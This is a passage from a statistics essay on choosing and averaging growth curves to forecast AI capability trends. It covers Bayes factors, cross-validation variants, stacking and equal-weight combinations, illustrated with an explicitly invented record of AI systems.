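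Whether the prior allows both positive and negative curvatures can matter as much as its width. An analyst asking whether growth is accelerating can restrict the prior to positive curvatures. At a width of 0.3, this raises the evidence against the exponential from 2:1 to 3.6:1, because the prior no longer puts any probability on negative curvatures, which fit badly. She should choose that restriction before she sees which way the data bend.

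### Ceilings and singularity dates

Comparing an exponential with a logistic is harder because a logistic becomes an exponential only as its ceiling goes to infinity. A flat prior on the ceiling also depends on the scale on which it is flat. Suppose a logistic with a ceiling below 16 times the current level makes the data three times as probable as the exponential does, and a logistic with a higher ceiling makes them exactly as probable as the exponential does. All three priors below run from the current level to 1,024 times that level.

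| Prior | Probability of a ceiling below 16 times the current level | Bayes factor for the logistic |
|---|---|---|
| Flat in the ceiling K | 1.5% | 1.03 |
| Flat in log K | 40% | 1.8 |
| Flat in 1/K | 94% | 2.9 |

An analyst could call any of these priors uninformative. If the prior that is flat in log K runs to 100 doublings above the current level instead of ten, the Bayes factor drops from 1.8 to 1.08. As this prior widens, the Bayes factor approaches 1, rather than zero as it does for the quadratic, because nearly all the logistics in the prior have ceilings so remote that they match the exponential over the record. With such a wide prior, a posterior probability of 50% for "the logistic" would be almost no evidence that growth will level off soon. The probability that the ceiling lies below some stated level is more useful to report.

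The singularity date creates a similar difficulty. In the hyperbolic trend, the date is T = 1/((p − 1)r₀), where p is the growth exponent and r₀ is the initial proportional growth rate. If growth starts at one doubling a year, r₀ is 0.69, and a prior for p that is flat between 1 and 2 implies an 86% chance of a singularity within ten years and a 42% chance of one within the first 2.5 years. A 2.5-year record without a singularity rules out those early dates, so the hyperbolic trend loses 42% of its prior on p, however well the remaining values fit. A prior that is flat in the date over a century has the opposite bias. Half of its probability falls on values of p below 1.03, which nobody could distinguish from an exponential in so short a record.

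Bartoš and Wagenmakers' formula doesn't cover a comparison between a logistic and a hyperbolic trend, since neither contains the other. Analysts have to compute the two marginal likelihoods by numerical integration, which is slower but feasible. Choosing the priors remains the harder problem. *Applications of Bayesian model selection to cosmological parameters* makes the related point that numerical accuracy matters little when the assumed prior range dominates the uncertainty in the answer.

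### BIC and other automatic priors

Many analysts avoid choosing a prior by using the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = k log n − 2 log L,

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of observations and L the highest likelihood that the curve can reach. Lower is better, and exp(−½ × the difference in BIC) approximates the Bayes factor. In the invented record, the quadratic's extra parameter costs log 14 = 2.6, and its better fit saves z² = 4. The difference of 1.4 gives a Bayes factor of 0.51 for the exponential.

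The formula implicitly assumes a unit-information prior, which carries about as much information as one observation. The prior is centred on the estimate, and its standard deviation is √n times the standard error, here √14 × 0.29 = 1.1. That width is not absurd, but it depends on the design of the record. With 28 systems over five years, the standard deviation would be 0.27, even though a longer record shouldn't change what we believed about curvature before seeing the data.

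Bartoš and Wagenmakers add that n can be surprisingly hard to determine. With METR's horizons, for example, an analyst could count 14,000 individual runs instead of 14 systems, and BIC would then favour the exponential by 16 to 1. Counting systems is better when most of the error comes from the scatter of systems around the trend.

Fractional and intrinsic Bayes factors use part of the data to build the prior. The fractional version starts from a flat prior, updates it with the likelihood raised to a small power b, and uses the rest of the likelihood to compare the curves. For the curvature, the result is exp(−(1 − b)z²/2)/√b. Three systems are the fewest that can determine a quadratic, so b can be set to 3/14, which gives 0.45. Setting b to 1/14 gives 0.58. The intrinsic version trains the prior on three actual systems, compares the curves on the other 11 and averages the results over the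 364 possible trios. Both methods remove the arbitrary width of the flat prior. But three systems released within a few months of one another provide very little information about curvature, so some trios produce extremely wide priors. An analyst who can state a believable range of growth rates would do better to base the prior on that range.

### When every curve is wrong

Posterior probabilities can mislead even when the prior is carefully chosen. They add up to 100% over the listed curves, as though one of them had generated the data, but nobody believes that AI progress follows an exact exponential, quadratic or logistic. *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) shows that when the candidates are about equally wrong, Bayesian model selection tends to support one with high confidence and reject the others. Yang and Zhu studied the problem because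 biologists kept finding implausibly high probabilities for particular evolutionary trees.

A Bayes factor can strongly favor one of two curves that are equally wrong. Suppose that two fixed curves are half a doubling apart at every date, that the true trend runs exactly halfway between them, and that systems scatter around it with a standard deviation of half a doubling. Each new system moves the logarithm of the Bayes factor up or down by about 1 at random, and these steps accumulate. After 14 systems, there is a 43% chance that one curve has a posterior probability above 95%. After 100 systems the chance is 77%, so false confidence becomes more common with more data.

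Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found such behaviour in published work. In one case, Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters had compared a base version of their well-known model of the economy with eight variants. One variant received a probability of 99% and the base version 1%, though Smets and Wouters continued with the base version. Oelrich and colleagues then resampled the data 1,000 times. In 35% of the resamples, some version had a probability above 99%, but five different versions won at least once.

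For linear regressions, Oelrich and colleagues derived how much the logarithm of the Bayes factor would vary from one dataset to another. The variance rises when the curves approximate the truth in very different ways, when they have flexibility that they don't share, and when the assumed scatter is smaller than the real scatter. If the true curvature in the invented record is 0.58, their formula gives a standard deviation of about 2.1, so a difference of one standard deviation changes the Bayes factor eightfold. If the real scatter is one doubling and the analyst assumes half a doubling, the standard deviation rises to 4.9, and the same difference changes the Bayes factor by a factor of more than 130.

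The straight line and the quadratic share a level and a slope, which keeps the variance down, but a logistic and a hyperbolic trend have less in common. Draper recommended choosing candidates that cover the extremes of what is possible. Oelrich and colleagues agree, provided the analyst can also include models between those extremes. They expect overconfident probabilities when there are only a few widely separated candidates, as is usual with AI trends.

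Two remedies weaken the conclusions directly. Huggins (2020), in *Robust and Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, averages the posterior probabilities over many resampled datasets. In the halfway example, this would reduce a probability of 95% to about 76%. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that ordinary Bayesian regression selected increasingly complicated equations as data accumulated, because it assumed equal scatter everywhere when the scatter was unequal. Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power, which they call the learning rate. With a power of one half and a prior standard deviation of 1, the Bayes factor for the exponential in the invented record moves from 0.57 to 1.1, which leaves no preference between the curves.

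## Should cross-validation leave out single points or the future?

Cross-validation compares curves without requiring any of them to be true. The analyst hides part of the data, fits each curve to the rest and records how much probability the fitted curve assigns to the hidden part. For a trend over time, the result depends heavily on which part she hides.

### Scoring predictions one point at a time

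The quantity to estimate is the expected log predictive density (ELPD), a score for how much probability a curve gives to data it has not seen. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, define it as

ELPD = Σᵢ ∫ p_true(ỹᵢ) log p(ỹᵢ | y) dỹᵢ,

where y is the observed data, ỹᵢ is a new value of observation i, p_true is the unknown distribution that such values come from, and p(ỹᵢ | y) is the curve's posterior predictive distribution. Higher scores are better. A difference of 1 between two curves means that the better one typically gives a whole new dataset about 2.7 times as much probability.

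Nobody knows p_true, so leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) uses the observed values in its place:

ELPD_LOO = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ),

where y₋ᵢ is all the data except observation i. Without this precaution, a curve that had already bent towards a point would get undeserved credit for predicting it.

In the invented record of 14 systems, suppose again that the estimated curvature is two standard errors from zero. With flat priors and a known scatter, the quadratic's LOO score is on average about 1.2 higher than the straight line's. Widening the prior standard deviation of the curvature from 3 to 10 would barely change that difference, although it raised the Bayes factor for the exponential from 1.4 to 4.7. This is because each LOO prediction comes from a posterior that includes the other 13 systems, which outweigh any wide prior.

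### Reweighting instead of refitting

Exact LOO needs a separate fit for every observation. Vehtari and colleagues instead reuse a single fit to all the data. A Bayesian fit usually produces thousands of draws, each a plausible set of parameter values θ. The method weights each draw by 1/p(yᵢ | θ) to imitate a fit without the observation yᵢ. The better a draw matches yᵢ, the less weight it gets, which cancels the influence of yᵢ on the fit.

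If that influence was large, a handful of draws can end up with nearly all the weight. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard formula for long tails, to the largest 20% of the weights and replaces them with smoother values. The fitted shape parameter k indicates how reliable the estimate is. Below 0.5, the weights have a finite variance and the estimate settles quickly as the number of draws grows. Between 0.5 and 1, the variance is infinite and convergence is slower, though results were good in practice up to 0.7. Above 1, the weights have no finite mean either. If k exceeds 0.7 for a few points, the analyst can refit the model without each of them in turn. If it exceeds 0.7 for many, the analyst can switch to K-fold cross-validation, which leaves out perhaps a tenth of the data at a time.

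With 14 points and a simple curve, refitting takes seconds, so the shortcut matters mainly for fits to thousands of individual task runs. A high k is still useful for identifying observations that dominate the fit. In the invented record these would probably be the first and last systems. The last system's own value has a weight of 49% in the quadratic's fitted value at that date, compared with 16% for a system in the middle.

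### How uncertain is a LOO difference?

Let Δᵢ be the difference between two curves' log scores for observation i, and Δ̄ the average of these differences. The usual standard error of the total is

SE = √( n/(n − 1) × Σ(Δᵢ − Δ̄)² ).

In the invented record this comes to about 2.1, so the quadratic's advantage of 1.2 could easily be due to chance. *Hierarchical Bayesian Regression for experimental psychology* uses a common rule of thumb that a difference counts only if it is above 4 and more than twice its standard error. The difference here would meet both conditions only if the estimated curvature were almost five standard errors from zero.

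Even 2.1 is probably too small. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, point out that the formula treats the Δᵢ as independent, although each observation also helps to fit the curve for the other n − 1 predictions. No general formula for the variance is unbiased. They simulated 2,000 datasets per setting, with 16 to 1,024 observations each, and compared two regressions, one with an extra term. The formula mostly understated the error when the dataset was small or the two regressions made similar predictions, and an outlier could bias the estimated difference itself. They regard fewer than about 100 observations as small, and trend comparisons in AI often have only a dozen.

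Sivula and colleagues found that when the extra term had no real effect, the estimated and true differences in predictive performance were negatively correlated. This is a problem when testing for curvature, because LOO tends to favor the larger regression in the datasets where it will predict new data worse. They are not very worried, because choosing wrongly between two regressions that predict alike does little harm. That is true for new observations within the range of the old ones, but a wrong choice can matter in a long forecast, because curves that nearly coincide over the record can end up far apart.

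### Interpolation and forecasting

Most points in a series have neighbours on both sides. If we leave out the seventh of 14 systems, six earlier and seven later ones remain, and any reasonable curve through them passes close to the missing point. The straight line and the quadratic with a curvature of 0.2 differ there by about 0.1 doublings, a fifth of the scatter. If we fix both curves and assume that the quadratic is true, this point favours it by 0.03 on average, and all 14 points together by only 0.3. A single system released a year after the record ends would favour it by 1.6.

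LOO includes a little forecasting. In the earlier example, predicting the last system from the other 13 is a forecast one step ahead, and predicting the first is a forecast backwards in time. These two tests supply about half of the quadratic's lead of 1.2. The other 12 tests are what Liu and Rue (2024), in *Leave-Group-Out Cross-Validation for Latent Gaussian Models*, call interpolation, or filling in missing values.

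### Leaving out the future

Leave-future-out cross-validation (LFO) predicts later points from earlier ones only. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, give the score for N observations as

ELPD_LFO = Σ log p(yᵢ₊₁, …, yᵢ₊M | y₁, …, yᵢ), summed from i = L to i = N − M,

where L is the smallest number of observations that the analyst considers enough for a prediction, and M is the number of steps ahead. Their algorithm reuses fits in much the same way as the LOO shortcut:

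1. Fit the curve to the first L observations and score its prediction of the next M.
2. Add one observation. Instead of refitting, multiply the weight of each existing draw by the probability it gives to the new observation, then smooth the weights and compute k.
3. If k is at most 0.7, use the weighted draws to score the next M observations. If k is higher, refit to everything up to this point, score the next M from the new fit and start the weights afresh.
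4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only M observations remain to predict, and add up the scores.

Bürkner and colleagues tested the shortcut on simulated series of 200 observations with L = 25, predicting one and four steps ahead. The series came from six processes: constant, linear and quadratic trends, each with and without errors that carried over from one observation to the next. The algorithm refitted the model at no more than 3% of the observations and closely matched exact LFO. LOO scores were too optimistic for every process except the plain constant, especially for those with a trend. Every fit used the formula that generated the data, so the simulations show that the shortcut is accurate but not how often LFO picks the right curve.

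They also analysed two real series. For 98 annual water levels of Lake Huron, with L = 20, exact one-step LFO gave −93.5, the shortcut gave −93.6 after three refits, and LOO gave −88.9. For the dates of Japan's cherry blossom, recorded on and off since the ninth century, exact LFO gave −2,345.7, the shortcut gave −2,344.9 with six refits for 727 predictions, and LOO gave −2,340.3. LOO overstated the predictive score by about five in both cases, more than the rule of thumb's threshold of 4. This error would cancel in a comparison if it were equal for both curves, but there is no reason to expect that when one curve is more flexible.

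### What a short series allows

Predicting M steps ahead from at least L of N systems gives N − L − M + 1 LFO scores. With 14 systems and at least eight for training, one-step prediction gives six scores and four-step prediction gives three. The three four-step blocks overlap, because they cover systems 9 to 12, 10 to 13 and 11 to 14. For a standard error, Bürkner and colleagues suggest using only every M-th score, but this leaves a single four-step score, which is too few. Sivula and colleagues add that LFO scores aren't strictly comparable with one another, because later predictions use more data.

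Early predictions also put a flexible curve at a disadvantage. The first eight systems cover only 16 months, and the standard error of the curvature is about four times as large as with the full record. If the true curvature were 0.2, the straight line would still score about 1.1 higher on average in one-step LFO with flat priors, because the quadratic's forecasts are so uncertain. The quadratic would score higher on average only if the true curvature exceeded 0.44. A prior standard deviation of 0.3, which the growth rates in the last section supported, removes most of this disadvantage and leaves the two curves nearly tied.

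An analyst could not tell from either result that the straight line will be almost eight doublings too low after five years. In this record, one step is ten weeks and four steps are nine months. A curve can be best at that range because it has few parameters, and still be the worst choice for forecasting several years ahead. Longer steps don't solve the problem, since they leave fewer scores and less training data. A direct test of a five-year forecast would need a record of more than six years, even with only 16 months for training. Older technologies have such records, but an analyst who uses them has to assume that AI trends bend in similar ways.

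### A run, a task, a system or a developer

Each of METR's horizons summarises many runs by one AI system on many tasks, so the analyst also has to choose which of four units to leave out.

| Unit left out | What the fit still includes | What the score tests |
|---|---|---|
| One run | The system's other runs on the same task | Whether repeated runs agree |
| One task | The system's results on all other tasks | Whether task length predicts success |
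| One AI system | Systems released before and after it | Whether the trend predicts a horizon from a release date |
| A developer's whole family of systems | Other developers' systems | Whether the trend carries over to another developer |

Cross-validation tests the trend only if it leaves out a whole system or family. If the analyst leaves out one of a system's thousand runs, the other 999 already determine that system's horizon, so whether the trend through all the horizons is straight or curved hardly affects the prediction for the missing run. Scoring all 14,000 runs this way would also give a tiny standard error, so a near tie between two curves would look like a precise finding even though the scores barely depended on the trend.

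Psychologists face the same choice when they decide whether to leave out single answers or whole people. *Probabilistic Inference*, a study of how people draw conclusions about urns, fitted each candidate model to 15 participants and predicted the sixteenth, because the aim was to generalise to new people. One model gave every person unrelated parameters, so it couldn't make predictions for a new person. Similarly, a model that gave every AI system its own horizon, with no trend connecting them, could predict held-out runs very well but couldn't forecast the next system's horizon.

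Liu and Rue treat all these schemes as cases of leave-group-out cross-validation:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | all data outside group Iᵢ),

where Iᵢ contains observation i and whatever else the analyst removes before predicting it. In LOO the group is the observation alone. In one-step LFO it also includes everything later, and in a test across developers it includes the developer's other systems. They insist that the analyst decide on the prediction task first. Their example is a set of exam results from pupils within classes within schools, where predicting a new pupil in a known class is a different task from predicting a pupil in a new school. For analysts who can't specify a task, their software forms the groups automatically from the observations that carry the most information about yᵢ. On a simple time series, that can mean removing the k − 1 nearest neighbours on each side as well.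 With k = 3, a prediction for a system in the middle of the invented record would have to bridge a gap of almost 14 months. This is harder than LOO, but later systems still inform the prediction.

For a forecast of the frontier, the left-out group should contain all later systems from every developer. Larger groups are more realistic but leave fewer tests. Sivula and colleagues expect the reliability of the standard error to depend on the number of groups when each group gets one joint score. Four developers would then count as four observations, however many systems they had released.

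### The dispute over LOO

Some psychologists object to LOO even when the data have no obvious time order. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, constructed three examples in which the data agree perfectly with a simple hypothesis. In one, exactly half of all trials succeed. The simple hypothesis fixes the chance of success at one half, while the complex one leaves it open. As the number of trials grows, the LOO difference in favor of the simple hypothesis approaches 1, which gives that hypothesis a weight of only 73% when the scores are converted into weights. Under some priors, additional supporting trials reduce its weight.

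This happens because both hypotheses are given all the data but one point before they predict that point. The extra data help only the hypothesis with parameters to estimate, and with enough data the complex hypothesis makes nearly the same predictions as the simple one. The same limit applies to trend curves. If the estimated curvature stayed at exactly zero as more systems were added, the straight line's LOO advantage over the quadratic would approach 1, a factor of 2.7. With 28 systems over five years and a prior standard deviation of 1, the Bayes factor for the exponential would already be 20, and it would keep growing.

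Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, replied that the true hypothesis is almost never on the list, so LOO's failure to identify it with certainty is a minor fault. They also object to turning LOO scores into weights without allowing for the scores' uncertainty, and prefer stacking, which chooses weights by the score of the combined forecast. If the complex hypothesis, after fitting, puts the chance of success very close to one half, they see little difference between reporting it and reporting the simple one. They would usually keep the complex one, provided it has sensible priors and passes checks of its fit. In their view, LOO can leave the choice open when every candidate is wrong, whereas a Bayes factor can be overconfident. The serious weaknesses they see in LOO are that it needs a great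 deal of data to detect small differences, and that it fails when the observed data don't represent future data or when their order matters.

In *Rejoinder* (2019), Gronau and Wagenmakers answered that prior probabilities only rank the candidates and don't require any of them to be true. They also argued that all data arrive in some order, so LOO always uses the future to predict the past. The marginal likelihood avoids this because it is a product of one-step-ahead predictions:

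p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Bürkner and colleagues note the same identity, which makes the log marginal likelihood equal to one-step LFO with L = 0. Setting L to 8 drops the first eight factors, which depend most on the prior. The difference between two curves' total scores on the last six systems is then the log Bayes factor for those systems, with the posterior from the first eight as the prior. Switching from Bayes factors to one-step LFO therefore changes how much the prior matters, but not the kind of prediction being scored.

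Researchers outside psychology have also taken sides. *Identifying the Best Approximating Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics* concludes that Bayes factors are inadequate for finding the best approximating evolutionary model and that LOO is the best form of cross-validation for this purpose. That recommendation doesn't apply to extrapolating a trend, where both sides of the dispute accept that plain LOO is the wrong test.

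The limit of 2.7 to 1 matters less for AI trends than Gronau and Wagenmakers' examples suggest, because hardly anyone believes that the curvature is exactly zero. It still means that a near tie in LOO is equally weak evidence for and against a straight line. Vehtari and colleagues' advice to keep the larger curve with a sensible prior suits forecasting, because the forecast then includes the uncertainty about the curvature. Their argument that it hardly matters which of two similar curves one reports applies only once the data have determined the curvature very precisely. Even with 28 systems over five years, changing the curvature by one standard error changes a forecast five years past the last system by almost three doublings. Their warning about unrepresentative data also applies to Bayes factors, because a product of predictions ten weeks ahead does not test a forecast five years ahead.

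## How can forecasts from several curves be averaged?

An analyst who can't settle on one curve can combine the forecasts of all of them in a weighted sum,

p(ỹ | y) = Σₖ wₖ p(ỹ | y, Mₖ),

where p(ỹ | y, Mₖ) is the predictive distribution of curve k and the weights wₖ are non-negative and add up to 1. The main difficulty is choosing the weights.

### Formulas for the weights

Bayesian model averaging weights each curve by its posterior probability:

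wₖ = p(y | Mₖ) p(Mₖ) / Σⱼ p(y | Mⱼ) p(Mⱼ).

The weight answers the question of how probable it is that curve k generated the data, assuming that one of the candidates did.

Pseudo-averaging, usually called pseudo-BMA, uses LOO scores in place of marginal likelihoods:

wₖ = exp(ELPDₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ELPDⱼ).

These weights reflect how well each curve, on its own, predicts an observation left out of its fit. In the invented record of 14 systems, the quadratic's average LOO lead of 1.2 gives it a weight of 77% and the exponential 23%. Unlike the weights from Bayesian model averaging, these hardly depend on the width of the prior.

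A bootstrap version of the weighting accounts for uncertainty in the LOO scores. It draws random shares α₁, …, αₙ that add up to 1, replaces each curve's total score with n Σ αᵢ × (score for observation i), and computes the weights from these totals. It repeats this many times and averages the weights. A curve whose lead depends on one or two observations then gets less weight.

Stacking chooses all the weights together, by maximising

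Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ).

Stacking finds the mixture of curves that would have predicted the left-out observations best, so a stacking weight of 20% does not mean that the curve has a 20% probability of being true. Statisticians first used stacking to combine point forecasts, and *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions (with Discussion)* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) extended it to whole predictive distributions.

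### Six systems and three curves

Suppose an analyst fixes an exponential, a quadratic and a logistic curve in advance and tests them on six new AI systems. For each system, the quadratic predicts half a doubling more than the exponential, and the logistic predicts half a doubling less. Each prediction has a standard deviation of half a doubling. Four systems match the exponential's prediction exactly, and two exceed it by 0.6 doublings.

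| Log score | Exponential | Quadratic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four systems on the exponential | −0.23 | −0.73 | −0.73 |
| Each of the two higher systems | −0.95 | −0.25 | −2.65 |
| Total for all six | −2.8 | −3.4 | −8.2 |

Because the curves have no parameters left to estimate, each total is also the log marginal likelihood. With equal priors, Bayesian model averaging and plain pseudo-averaging therefore give the same weights, proportional to e^(−2.8), e^(−3.4) and e^(−8.2). Stacking gives the logistic zero weight because it never predicts better than the exponential. If the quadratic has weight w, the total score exceeds that of the exponential alone by 4 log(1 − 0.39w) + 2 log(1 + 1.01w), which is highest at w = 0.19.

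| Method | Exponential | Quadratic | Logistic | Quadratic, if the pattern repeats over 60 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging, plain pseudo-averaging | 64% | 35% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Bootstrapped pseudo-averaging | 61% | 38% | 0.7% | about 10% |
| Stacking | 81% | 19% | 0% | 19% |

### Is the true process among the candidates?

The last column shows the effect of more data. Bayesian model averaging adds up the evidence, so the exponential's lead of 0.6 over six systems becomes a lead of 6 over 60, and the quadratic gets almost no weight. This is appropriate if one of the curves generated the data, which statisticians call the M-closed situation. Nold, Meinfelder and Kaplan (2024) point out in *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* that software for Bayesian model averaging typically assumes this situation by default. AI trends fit the M-open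 situation better, where none of the candidates is true and nobody can write down the true process. Bayesian model averaging still converges on the single curve closest to the truth by log score, even if a mixture would predict better. Stacking maximises the average score, which stays the same when the pattern repeats, so it can keep a mixture however much data accumulate.

Yao and colleagues compare Bayesian model averaging with stacking on data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. Their eight candidate models have the same standard deviation and integer means from 1 to 8. Each observation raises the log odds of the candidate at 3 over the one at 4 by 0.1 on average, so Bayesian model averaging eventually puts all its weight on 3. Stacking settles at roughly 60% on 3 and 40% on 4. Over 500 repetitions, stacking had the better log score except in extremely small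 samples.

Even the stacked forecast is slightly too wide, because a mixture of two bell curves is wider than either alone. In the discussion printed with the paper, Winkler and three co-authors note that averaging quantiles would recover the truth exactly, by adding 60% of each percentile of the candidate at 3 to 40% of the same percentile of the candidate at 4. Averaging quantiles would be a serious mistake for trend curves. The earlier five-year forecasts were 2.3, 10 and 17.7 doublings, each with a standard deviation of about 1.3. With equal weights, averaging their quantiles gives 10 ± 1.3, as though the curves agreed, while averaging their densities gives a standard deviation of 6.4.

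If every candidate is wrong in the same direction, no weighting can remove the error. In the same discussion, Clyde moves the true mean from 3.4 to 42. Bayesian model averaging then picks the candidate with mean 8, and stacking can do no better.

### Tests on regressions and real data

Yao and colleagues also simulated an outcome that depended on 15 predictors. When each candidate regression contained only one predictor, so that none could be right, stacking predicted new data better than the six rival methods, which included Bayesian model averaging and selecting a single model. When the candidates were nested and the largest was true, nearly every method found it once the sample was large. Bayesian model averaging did not, even though it assumes that one of the candidates is true. Yao and colleagues blame the priors for the coefficients.

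Their largest real dataset covers 3,020 households in Bangladesh that had to decide whether to abandon a well contaminated with arsenic. Stacking gave most of the weight to a regression with flexible curves for distance and arsenic level, 9% to a plain regression, and almost none to the most complicated candidate. The plain regression helped even though it is a special case of the flexible one, because the flexible curve wobbled at very short distances, at the edge of the data, and the plain regression damped the wobble a little.

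Stacking can still overfit. Grünwald and de Heide (2018), in *Invited discussion to the paper "Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions"*, generated 50 points, about half of them exactly at the origin and the rest scattered around a flat line. The candidates were polynomials of up to degree 30. The stacked curve strayed from the flat line less than the Bayesian model average did, but more than the curve from a method that raises the likelihood to a power below 1. Stacking caught up with that method at about 80 points, and Bayesian model averaging did so at about 120. They attribute the problem to the log score, on which a mixture of individually bad curves can do well. They kept only simulated datasets on which the LOO shortcut looked reliable, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the result.

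### How far one system can move the weights

In the example with six systems, suppose one of the two higher systems were 0.3 doublings higher or lower, which is well within the assumed scatter.

| Position of that system above the exponential | Quadratic's weight in Bayesian model averaging | Quadratic's weight in stacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 doublings | 23% | 0% |
| 0.6 doublings | 35% | 19% |
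| 0.9 doublings | 50% | 45% |

In the earlier example, the quadratic is 7.7 doublings above the exponential after five years. With that gap, one system moves the stacked forecast's mean from 10 to 13.5 doublings, a factor of 11. Stacking is so unstable here because the score hardly depends on the weights. With the original six systems, the best mixture scores only 0.04 more than the exponential alone, and any weight on the quadratic from 0 to 50% gives a score within 0.1 of the maximum.

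Yao and colleagues found LOO estimates poor when there were fewer than five observations per parameter. A quadratic with unknown scatter has four parameters, so it would need at least 20 systems. More data don't always help. In the published discussion, Bakka and colleagues compared spatial models of fish larvae and could not separate the best five once they allowed for uncertainty in the LOO scores. They objected that stacking would give these five "highly arbitrary weights".

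One remedy is to put a prior on the weights by adding log w₁ + log w₂ + log w₃ to the stacking score. This has about the same effect as crediting each curve with one extra system. In the example, the weights become 44% for the exponential, 38% for the quadratic and 18% for the logistic. The quadratic's weight now stays between 33% and 42% when the analyst moves the same system up or down. The weights are much more stable, but most of the logistic's 18% comes from the prior.

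*Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (Yao, Pirš and colleagues, 2021) lets the weights vary with the inputs and uses a prior to pull them towards one another. This helps when different candidates predict well in different conditions. *Local Prediction Pools* (2021) similarly judges forecasters on their record in conditions like the current ones. A few dozen AI systems provide little data for learning how the weights vary.

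### Prediction pools and equal weights

Economists developed a method for time series that is similar to stacking. The "optimal prediction pool" of John Geweke and Gianni Amisano uses the weights that maximise the combined forecast's log score over past one-step-ahead predictions, as in LFO. In their reply to the discussion, Yao and colleagues recommend that stacking also use one-step-ahead predictions when the aim is to predict the next observation. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), Geweke and Amisano showed that adding a clearly inferior model can substantially improve a pool, and that a model's weight doesn't measure its contribution to the score.

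An analyst who cares mostly about extreme outcomes can choose the pool's weights to optimise a score that concentrates on the tails. In the simulations in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts* (2020), pools weighted this way predicted the tails best when the candidate models were clearly wrong, but the ordinary log score gave better weights even for the tails when the models were nearly right. In a record of 14 systems, only one or two would fall in either tail, so there would be almost no data for choosing the weights.

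Equal weights often outperform more sophisticated ways of averaging forecasts, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research. This finding is known as the forecast combination puzzle. The usual explanation is that equal weights are biased but have no estimation error, while the possible gain from optimal weights is often too small to make up for the error in estimating them. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two combinations of the same forecasts must have surprisingly different weights before their accuracy differs meaningfully.

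In *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) distinguish between trying to match the best single candidate forecast and trying to beat every candidate by combining them, because the two aims call for different methods. They suggest including the simple average as another candidate, which avoids much of the loss of accuracy from estimating weights.

This evidence supports equal weights for forecasting the next few AI systems, where the curves give similar forecasts. It is much less informative about a five-year forecast, where the curves are far apart and even moderate changes in the weights matter. Equal weights would also give the logistic a third of the total weight in the example with six systems, although it predicted the two higher systems very badly.

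### Duplicate candidates

An average with equal weights also depends on how many curves of each type the analyst lists. If the list has three superexponential curves and one logistic, equal weights put 75% on acceleration before anyone looks at the data. Bayesian model averaging has the same problem if each curve gets the same prior probability. The table shows the effect of listing the quadratic three times in the example with six systems.

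| Method | Quadratic listed once | Quadratic listed three times, combined weight |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33% | 60% |
| Bayesian model averaging, equal prior per curve | 35% | 62% |
| Stacking | 19% | 19% |

Copies distort both forms of pseudo-averaging in the same way. They don't distort stacking, because they add no new mixtures to choose from. Yao and colleagues confirmed this using 15 observations, adding more and more copies of the candidate at 4 to their list of normal distributions. The forecasts from Bayesian model averaging got worse, while the stacked forecast stayed essentially the same.

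An analyst using Bayesian model averaging can easily fix the problem by dividing the prior first among the exponential, logistic and superexponential families and then within each family. In the example, this returns the quadratic's combined weight to 35%. Where feasible, Yao and colleagues prefer to fit one larger model that contains the separate candidates as special cases.

Stacking doesn't solve the harder problem of near-duplicate curves. In the opening example, a quadratic and a hyperbolic trend nearly coincided for two years but differed by a factor of more than 20 after six. Two years of data might determine their combined stacking weight, but the split between them would be almost arbitrary, and the six-year forecast depends heavily on that split.

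### Weights beyond the data

Stacking based on LOO assumes that future inputs will resemble past ones. Yao and colleagues explain that an analyst can correct for a known difference by weighting observation i by p_future(xᵢ)/p_past(xᵢ), which gives more weight to observations that resemble future ones. In a trend, the input is the release date, and no past system has a future release date, so every weight is zero.

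A curve that matches the exponential up to the last system and then stops growing gets the same score as the exponential in every test on the existing data. Bayesian model averaging therefore leaves the odds between the two at their prior value, and stacking can split the weight between them in any way without changing its score. Near-term scores are relevant to a five-year forecast only if the analyst assumes that the same formula will continue to hold.

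Letting the weights change over time doesn't remove this assumption, because an analyst would then have to extrapolate the weights as well as the curves. Several contributors to the discussion recommend time-varying weights because the best forecaster can change, and Yao and colleagues suggest penalizing abrupt changes in the weights.

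## Can one flexible growth equation replace the choice between curves?

Instead of weighting separate curves, an analyst can fit one larger equation that contains them as special cases. For growth curves, the simplest such equation is the one behind the hyperbolic trend,

dy/dt = r y^p,

with the growth exponent p now free to be 1 or less. The data then estimate p in the same way as a slope, and nobody has to choose between an exponential and its rivals.

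### One exponent, three kinds of growth

Dividing both sides by y^p and integrating from the start gives, for any p other than 1,

y^(1−p) = y₀^(1−p) + (1 − p) r t.

The solution is easier to read in terms of the starting proportional growth rate, g = r y₀^(p−1):

y = y₀ [1 + (1 − p) g t]^(1/(1−p)).

With p below 1, y grows as a power of time. At p = 1/2, for example, the outer exponent is 2 and y follows a parabola. Percentage growth keeps falling, but y never reaches a ceiling. As p approaches 1, the formula turns into the exponential y₀e^(gt). With p above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at

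T = 1/((p − 1) g),

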